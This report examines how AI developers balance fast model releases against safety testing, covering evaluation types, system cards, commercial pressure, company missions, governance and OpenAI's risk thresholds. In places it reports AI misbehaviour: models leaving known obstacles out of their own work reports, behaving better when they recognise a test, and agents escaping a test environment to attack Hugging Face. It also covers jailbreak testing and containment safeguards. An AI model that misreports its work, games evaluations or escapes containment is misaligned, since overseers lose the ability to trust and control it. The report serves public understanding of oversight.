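# How fast-moving AI companies balance release speed against safety evaluation

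## How a model reaches users and where testing fits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them through chat applications and through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they usually publish some of the results. Fast releases conflict with careful testing because new versions now come out every month or two, a thorough test of a single risk can take as long, and a company's income depends on having a competitive model on sale.

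A second group of companies builds products on models that others have trained, and trains no frontier models of its own. Elicit, for example, makes a research assistant for searching and summarising scientific papers. These companies also have to choose between releasing a product sooner and checking it more, though on a smaller scale and with less control over the underlying model.

### From training run to general release

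Work on a model begins with pretraining. Over weeks or months, a large cluster of computers adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

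In post-training, engineers train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes behaviour like that of the best attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for a coding model released in November 2025, lists training tasks such as writing code changes, reviewing code and answering programmers' questions. Much of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests also happens at this stage.

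During a training run, engineers save many copies of the model, called checkpoints. The checkpoint that testers receive may differ from the one that customers get.

Once a checkpoint is useful, the company's own staff start doing real work with it. This internal deployment means a model can do damage before any customer has seen it, for instance as a coding agent with access to the company's systems. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol this way before their release in November 2026, under controls similar to those for outside users.

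The last steps are staged release, in which a company gives the model to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in, and general release to anyone who signs up or pays. Some models never reach the final step in their full form. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards (measures that limit harm) in cybersecurity and biology, goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Users therefore receive a model together with its safeguards, and a company can change either.

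METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Most of the pressure on testing comes in the release window, the time between a near-final checkpoint and the planned release date. Reports of shortened testing concern this period.

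### What the tests measure, and who runs them

A safety evaluation is any test of whether a model can cause serious harm, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. These questions need different experiments.

Some tests of what a model can do measure uplift, which is how much the model helps people who have it compared with people who do not. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared people without a scientific background who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result does not establish that the same people could carry out the protocols in a laboratory.

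A model's ability to do something is a poor guide to whether it tends to do it. The institute also tested whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, using simplified tasks that told them to do so. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute had no evidence that models released up to October 2025 had attempted this spontaneously. To learn what a model tends to do, testers have to give it an ordinary task with an opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does. They might ask an agent to repair a program, make part of the job impossible, and check whether the agent discloses the failure in its final report. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI said the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

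To test a model's safeguards, experts look for a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies enormously. For certain malicious requests, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. Testers can estimate how much harder a safeguard makes misuse, but they cannot show that it is unbreakable.

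The three kinds of test can interfere with one another. If a model refuses to help with a simulated attack, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling, so developers make special versions for capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes results from a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, used to measure how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. Tests of inclination have a worse problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than its predecessor did, so good behaviour in its tests is weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a model that could not recognise them.

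Developers run most of these tests themselves and hire specialists where their staff lack the expertise. Outside evaluators do some of the rest. The UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its report. In 2026 it published an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on capability and safeguard testing. METR, another outside evaluator, focuses on how much work models can do on their own. Most outside evaluators work at a distance, but a few companies have begun to discuss embedded evaluators, who would work inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

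### What a system card reports

The developer collects the results in a system card, which it normally publishes with the model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, starts with the capabilities that matter under Anthropic's frontier safety policy, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known, but not novel, chemical and biological weapons, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. The card then covers cyber tests, answers to harmful requests, and behaviour as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update of two models, covers some of the same topics and adds sections on mental health, users under 18, hallucinations, and whether the models obey restrictions and warnings.

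Cards contain unflattering results. In tests as an agent without the extra safeguards of the commercial product, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic compared. The product's safety therefore relies on those safeguards, which include misuse classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Classifiers also block harmless requests by mistake. Customers notice these mistakes at once but can't see the attacks that classifiers prevent. Anthropic set a temporarily wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce such errors, and in November it advertised about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests in Fable 5.2 than in its predecessor.

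A system card, however detailed, is the developer's own account. The company chooses most of the tests, interprets the scores and decides whether a result crosses one of its thresholds. Outsiders can check a card's reasoning more easily than its measurements.

### What testing and release both need

Calendar time is the most obvious shortage. Computers can run thousands of automated questions overnight, but a study with human participants takes longer because it needs recruitment, working sessions and grading. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to produce a piece of work with the model's help in each of two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished in that time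 without the model. Graders then had to judge the submissions and estimate how long the work would have taken unaided.

If all 32 participants worked the full 16 hours, the same exercise took 512 hours of specialist labour before any grading. Few people understand both dangerous biology and the weaknesses of language models, and the company can also use their skills for other work, such as building the safeguards or improving the model for paying laboratories.

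Testing also consumes computing power. The UK AI Security Institute generally repeated each task ten times per model because a model's answers vary, and one attempt at a long agent task can take hours of computation. The same chips could train the next model or serve customers. Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing capacity and infrastructure, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It still took on another $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, as The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports. That quarter the company earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Using computing time for testing instead of serving customers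 therefore gives up revenue, though the amount per hour may be higher or lower than this average.

The fourth scarce resource is a checkpoint that has stopped changing. Engineers keep improving a model until shortly before release, so testers must either start early on a version that nobody will use or wait and have fewer days to test. A few days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR evaluated AI research ability using an early version of the underlying model, which was stronger at AI research than the version on sale. Testing the stronger version errs on the side of caution because it overestimates the released model's ability. If a model improves late in training, testing an early version would underestimate its ability.

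Testing can lead a company to change the checkpoint being tested. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Safety tests are meant to prompt such fixes, but each fix produces a slightly different model, and earlier results apply to it only if we assume the change was small. Repeating all the tests would take more of the other three resources.

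### The commercial setting

How long a company can wait to release a model depends partly on its rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into an index and tracks which model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, each holding it for a median of about seven weeks. This is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts, because Epoch AI scores models in retrospect and counts any improvement on the top score as a change of leader, however slight. It notes that several of the periods would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant improvements. The figure also does not measure how long safety testing took.

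Individual companies release models at a similar pace. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at gaps of eight, four and seven weeks. Work on successive models can overlap, so a four-week gap does not imply four weeks of testing. But the same specialists may have to finish with one model while the next is already waiting. TecAdmin, a small technology site that took its dates from the vendors, lists eight models released by Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI in ten days in November 2026.

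AI companies' revenues are large, but the most quoted figures are run rates, which are unaudited projections. A run rate extrapolates recent revenue to a year, typically by multiplying the latest month by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic put its own at about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Reports of OpenAI's run rate disagree. PYMNTS gives nearly $50 billion, while Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentator's scoreboard from late November, gives about $70 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the quarterly figure to an unnamed person. Four such quarters would total $40 billion, which, allowing for growth, fits the lower estimate better.

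The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Their figures are only loosely comparable, but the growth is clear. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August.

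At $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in roughly $1.6 billion a week. Delaying one model by a week would cost it an unknown fraction of that, since customers would keep paying for the older models. The larger worry for a company is that customers will move to a rival and stay there. Anthropic also went public in November 2026. In its prospectus, it warned investors that advanced systems could produce outputs that "could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", as reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Its investors therefore have an interest in both releasing models quickly and avoiding a serious accident.

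### Companies that build on other companies' models

A product company such as Elicit begins its work after a developer has released a model. It pays for access to the model, writes instructions for it, connects it to databases or other tools, and sells the result. It has no pretraining run to inspect and usually can't change the model's weights. Its own tests check the product, for example whether a summary matches the paper or whether a search misses relevant studies.

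Frequent model releases create maintenance work for the companies that build products on them. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, for instance, programmers could no longer turn off its step-by-step reasoning or force it to use a particular tool, and requests that tried to force one returned an error. A product company can stay on an older model until the developer retires it. If it switches, it has to check, on the developer's schedule, whether its product still works as well as before.

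A scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a job, can also affect safety by making the model more capable than it was in the developer's tests. The UK AI Security Institute used a software engineering benchmark to compare models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outsiders had built. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap was smaller in the institute's most recent tests, but it could not determine why.

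## Stating a safety mission that can affect a release

A company with revenue to protect and rivals close behind has many reasons to release a model early. Its leaders often cite the company's mission, a short public statement of its purpose, to explain why they would hold one back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have all published missions that mention safety or the benefit of humanity. Whether a mission affects a release depends less on its wording than on who appoints the directors and what those directors are allowed to consider.

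### What the companies promise

OpenAI's mission, according to its 2018 Charter, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Most of the Charter consists of broad principles, but one promise is unusually specific. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a later essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI listed this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the ways it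 had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

*Our principles*, published in April 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), sets out five principles that do not include the promise to step aside for a safer project. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer do so, but the documents don't fully support that, because the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it continues. This is weaker than the promise because it is a forecast, and he neither commits OpenAI to stopping nor indicates who would decide. He also promised to be open about changes to OpenAI's operating principles but did not mention the older promise, so it is unclear which document OpenAI would follow if a rival got close.

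The wording of OpenAI's mission also changed in its US tax returns, where its non-profit arm has to describe that mission each year. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) compared the filings for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to help the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2021 it intended to develop and deploy safe AI itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely" to its promise to benefit humanity. The 2024 filing kept only one sentence, which matches the mission in the Charter, and dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

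In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) connected the loss of "safely" with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business. The word probably matters less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had used the shorter sentence in its Charter for years, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) still described the mission as including safe development. Losing the phrase about financial return matters more for release speed, because a business that sells shares to outside investors needs to generate a return, and the old wording had denied that need.

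Anthropic's purpose is shorter and has a firmer legal footing. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Elsewhere Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI. Neither version helps much in deciding when to launch a particular model. Executives could cite the word "responsibly" in the certificate to argue either for waiting six weeks to run more tests or for releasing now to get a useful defensive tool to hospitals.

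Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, tries to avoid the conflict between release speed and safety by having no interim products to release. It describes its plan as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses human abilities across a wide range of tasks. It argues that without product cycles, short-term commercial pressure cannot distort its safety work. It also intends to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but does not say how it would measure whether safety is ahead.

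The company repeated the phrase about one product in July 2026, in Safe Superintelligence and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). But a laboratory without customers needs investors, and this one has reportedly raised $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and that one investor expected a first model within days. The article relied partly on estimates and rumour, so it is weak evidence that the plan has changed, but it suggests that the plan does not remove pressure from investors.

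### Who can act on the words

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders. This allows directors to delay a profitable launch but seldom requires them to, since a board can meet its duty by weighing both sides and deciding to release. Each company has therefore added a second body with power over the board.

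OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring if it met certain conditions. The non-profit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns around a quarter of the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, but it alone appoints the directors and can remove them. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This rule is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty.

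The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the business's board meetings and see the information its directors see, but he cannot be a director.

The memorandum has gaps. Most of the same people can sit on both boards, because only the committee's chair and one other director have to serve on the Foundation's board alone. The Foundation could also give up the special shares through which it controls the business. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the mission in the business's certificate of incorporation, but not before editing the Charter. Although it has to publish the Charter, OpenAI could probably drop the promise to assist a rival more easily than it could change the mission.

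Anthropic's second body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors. At first it could choose one of five directors, and that proportion was to grow over time and as the company reached milestones. It can now appoint four of seven, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trust's published role is to select directors and advise the company. Trustees who disagreed with a launch would therefore have to work through the directors they had appointed. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can stop a release directly.

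Anthropic's founders effectively control the other three board seats. They own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but a special class of stock gives them 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, so outside investors cannot dissolve it if any founder objects. But if the founders' shares count in the shareholder vote, the seven founders could dissolve the trust without anyone else's support.

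### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares. The company kept the trust and its public benefit form, but it now has a share price, which investors can push down within minutes of an announcement they dislike.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that he expects Anthropic's share price to react when the company makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, and investors to apply pressure as a result. He also said that if the trustees wanted two more months of tests on an advanced model and the founders did not, the founders and employees could together neutralise the trust.

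The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in its shares, an average of about $44 million each, though individual holdings surely vary widely. An engineer who argues for delaying a release may now be arguing against her own financial interest and her colleagues'.

At the opening ceremony Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Eleven days later he gave some evidence that it would keep this promise. WPXI reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how far a model does what its developers and users intend). He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical leading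 model has held first place in Epoch AI's index, so the delay could cause Anthropic to miss a period in first place.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which is some evidence that the market doesn't punish every safety delay. The evidence is weak because it covers a single day's trading and the price may have risen for other reasons. Postponing the training of a future model also doesn't take any current product off the market, so investors have not yet seen Anthropic give up current revenue.

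Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the agreement between Anthropic's founders and its trust had helped the company hold back its Mythos model for several months in 2026, when they believed they were ahead of their rivals. A delay while Anthropic was behind would be a harder case.

### A test for mission statements

For a mission to stop a launch, somebody has to be able to work out from it when to stop. That takes four things:

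- a decision that the statement applies to, such as whether to release a model;
- a person or body that takes the decision;
- a condition that others can observe;
- a consequence when the condition is met.

The mission statement in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation does not specify who judges whether development is responsible, what would count as irresponsible, or what would happen then. Its phrase "develop and maintain" covers everything the company does, so the statement applies to no decision in particular. Although such a certificate is meant to be general, and the trust supplies some of the people who would judge, nobody in a launch meeting could use the statement to show that a delay was required.

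OpenAI's promise to assist a rival does better. It addresses the decision whether to keep competing for AGI, and it commits OpenAI to stop and help the other project if a condition is met. That condition is only partly observable. It includes a probability and a time limit, but the probability depends on a forecast, and people will disagree about which projects are "value-aligned". The Charter does not specify who makes these judgements. If OpenAI makes them itself, it has an interest in concluding that no rival qualifies.

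Even with all four parts, the promise would not affect most launches, because it concerns the end of a race to AGI. OpenAI could release a badly tested chatbot without breaking it. The Safety and Security Committee's power is much better suited to ordinary releases, since it lets an identifiable group of people halt a specific launch. However, the memorandum doesn't describe any findings that would require the committee to do so.

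A statement with all four parts might read: "Our safety committee will postpone a release by at least four weeks if outside testers find a jailbreak that works on most dangerous biology requests." Companies that write such rules usually put them in a frontier safety policy, which they can revise as models change. One reason to keep this detail out of a mission is that it can become outdated. Altman now thinks OpenAI's worries about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, were misplaced, and a permanent rule based on those worries would have become outdated. But without such detail, a mission's effect on a release depends on who interprets it.

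### Are missions just marketing?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt safety missions, because a vague one is compatible with almost any decision, helps with recruitment and is easy to publish. The Decoder read Altman's five principles as a justification for business decisions that OpenAI had already made. Altman attributes OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power to its belief in universal prosperity in one passage, which closely fits that reading. Under his fifth principle, adaptability, OpenAI reserves the right to change the others. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

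Anthropic's record with the US military is harder for either side to use as evidence. The company made its models available to defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asked what part of that was AI for humanity. Yet Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the government then designated it a supply chain risk. That refusal was expensive, so it is hard to call it marketing, but nobody could have predicted both decisions from the mission statement.

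Defenders of missions reply that a public promise lets other people, including staff, hold a company to it. Kreps observed that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of safety, and a company that depends on scarce specialists has to care if they feel deceived. Their main sanction is to leave, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, with a public warning about the risks of increasingly powerful AI. A resignation can embarrass a company, but it also removes a critic from discussions of the next release. Directors can do more without leaving, particularly at OpenAI, where they may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

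The defenders' best evidence is that the purpose OpenAI stated in 2015 gave two attorneys general legal leverage over the company ten years later. OpenAI began as a charity for the benefit of all humanity, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. After the two attorneys general intervened, the company kept the non-profit in control and accepted the conditions on safety. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, welcomed the requirement to write the charitable mission into the business's own certificate. If OpenAI and California disagree about the memorandum, a court in San Francisco will decide.

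That leverage depended on OpenAI's charitable status. Anthropic is not a charity, so no attorney general represents humanity in the same way, and its mission depends more on the trust and the founders. Outsiders also have trouble checking how OpenAI uses its new powers. The business must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, but the memorandum does not require the safety committee to publish its decisions on individual models, so the committee could delay a release, or decide not to, without the public finding out.

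## Setting release conditions in advance

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its mandate doesn't list the test results that would require it to. Companies put that kind of detail in a frontier safety policy. METR found commitments in these policies to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the measures to contain it are ready.

### Why the rule should come first

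Suppose a company tests a new model a week before launch, and the model answers 62% of a set of hard questions about growing viruses. Without a rule set in advance, the staff have to decide that week whether 62% is dangerous. The sales team has already promised the model to customers, and a rival has just released a better one. There are always fair reasons to doubt a test. The questions may appear in textbooks, or good written answers may be of little use in a laboratory. People who want to launch will look hard for such doubts only when the score is high.

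If the company had decided a year earlier that any score above 50% requires extra safeguards, the same people could raise the same doubts, but they would have to argue for an exception. Whoever set that threshold would not have known which product it would delay or for how long, and so would have had less at stake. For a similar reason, medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before they collect data.

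An early rule also gives engineers time to prepare. A misuse classifier for biology can take months to build and test, so a company that learns in launch week that it needs one must choose between a long delay and an unprotected release. OpenAI's policy is to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before a formal finding. Starting early shortens the delay that following the rule would cause, which makes the company more likely to follow it.

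These advantages shrink if executives can rewrite the rule in launch week, or if the rule is too vague for anyone to tell when the company has broken it. OpenAI's framework has had both problems.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first policy of this kind. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only risks of "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three capabilities and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

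| Capability | High threshold | Required at High | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
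| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the High level, the requirements vary by capability. A model that greatly speeds up AI research requires only security controls, which mainly protect it from theft and tampering. That category places no other conditions on OpenAI using the model internally or selling it.

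OpenAI designed these rules for frequent releases. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or reviews by outside experts, happen periodically or when the automated results warrant them. If OpenAI adapts or compresses a model it has already rated below High, the new model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. This saves a great deal of testing time, but it also means that a release's safety can depend on a deep dive into an earlier model.

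### From a biology test to a required safeguard

In the biology category, for example, a test result is supposed to lead to a safeguard. OpenAI's automated tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release of the agent, including practical tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffold, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may find a better technique later.

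Staff compare the scores with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance chosen beforehand as signs that the model may have reached High or Critical. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It also considers how reliable the tests are, so a high score alone does not determine its conclusion.

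If the model has reached High, the staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the plausible ways the model could contribute to a biological attack and matches each with a safeguard, a way to measure that safeguard, and a level of effectiveness it must reach. For example, a novice might use a jailbreak to get instructions. OpenAI could train the model to refuse and add a classifier to catch what gets through, then measure how much effort experts need to defeat both and how quickly engineers can fix a new jailbreak. It could also restrict the most sensitive abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. The advisory group then recommends release, more testing, or stronger safeguards.

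The procedure is detailed, but the published framework specifies neither which scores indicate High capability nor how effective safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the second version, promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, judged the new version clearer than the old but "underspecified". It said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs.

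That criticism is largely right about what outsiders can check, because a reader of the framework can establish only whether OpenAI followed the procedure. If OpenAI released a model whose classifier stopped 90% of dangerous requests, nobody outside the company could show that it had set a requirement of 99%. OpenAI may still have fixed every number internally before testing began, which would give its staff some protection from launch pressure.

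### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group, which, according to the framework, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

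The final decision therefore rests with the person who is also responsible for revenue and the launch schedule. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, so an executive who overrules the group at least leaves a record. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and under the 2025 framework the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI's later agreement with California strengthened the committee's position.

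The advisory group also depends on staff to produce its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet include standards for the Critical level. Until OpenAI wrote them, an instruction to halt development took their place. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

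On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework. Another reason to change the framework was that in July, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework's wording no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

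OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) quotes the thresholds from the 2025 version, so the promised update had apparently not arrived. The company did specify that Critical safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing new attacks with the model, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. But it set those requirements while preparing the launch, which is what a rule written in advance is meant to prevent.

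OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It is unclear whether this satisfied the framework's instruction to "halt further development", because the framework does not specify whether a halt covers all training or only training that adds capability, or whether it starts when OpenAI suspects a Critical capability or when it confirms one. OpenAI's practice elsewhere favours the earlier starting point, since it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

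The rules have kept changing. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should need structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. It also said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is looser than the 2025 framework's rule that the group reviews each covered deployment. On 1 December, OpenAI also proposed industry-wide capability limits,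 according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

A company that keeps to its rule can lose customers to a rival that has no such rule. The 2025 framework has a clause for this case. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

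- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can download a rival's model that designs pathogens, refusing such requests in ChatGPT mostly inconveniences legitimate biologists. The argument is much less convincing for harm that a model causes on its own. A rival's badly controlled agent doesn't make OpenAI's agents any safer to run, so the two risks add up.

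The third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only slows one. If OpenAI required a safeguard to stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 70% and still be more protective. Another company with a similar clause could then treat 70% as the standard to beat. The first condition should prevent such large reductions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

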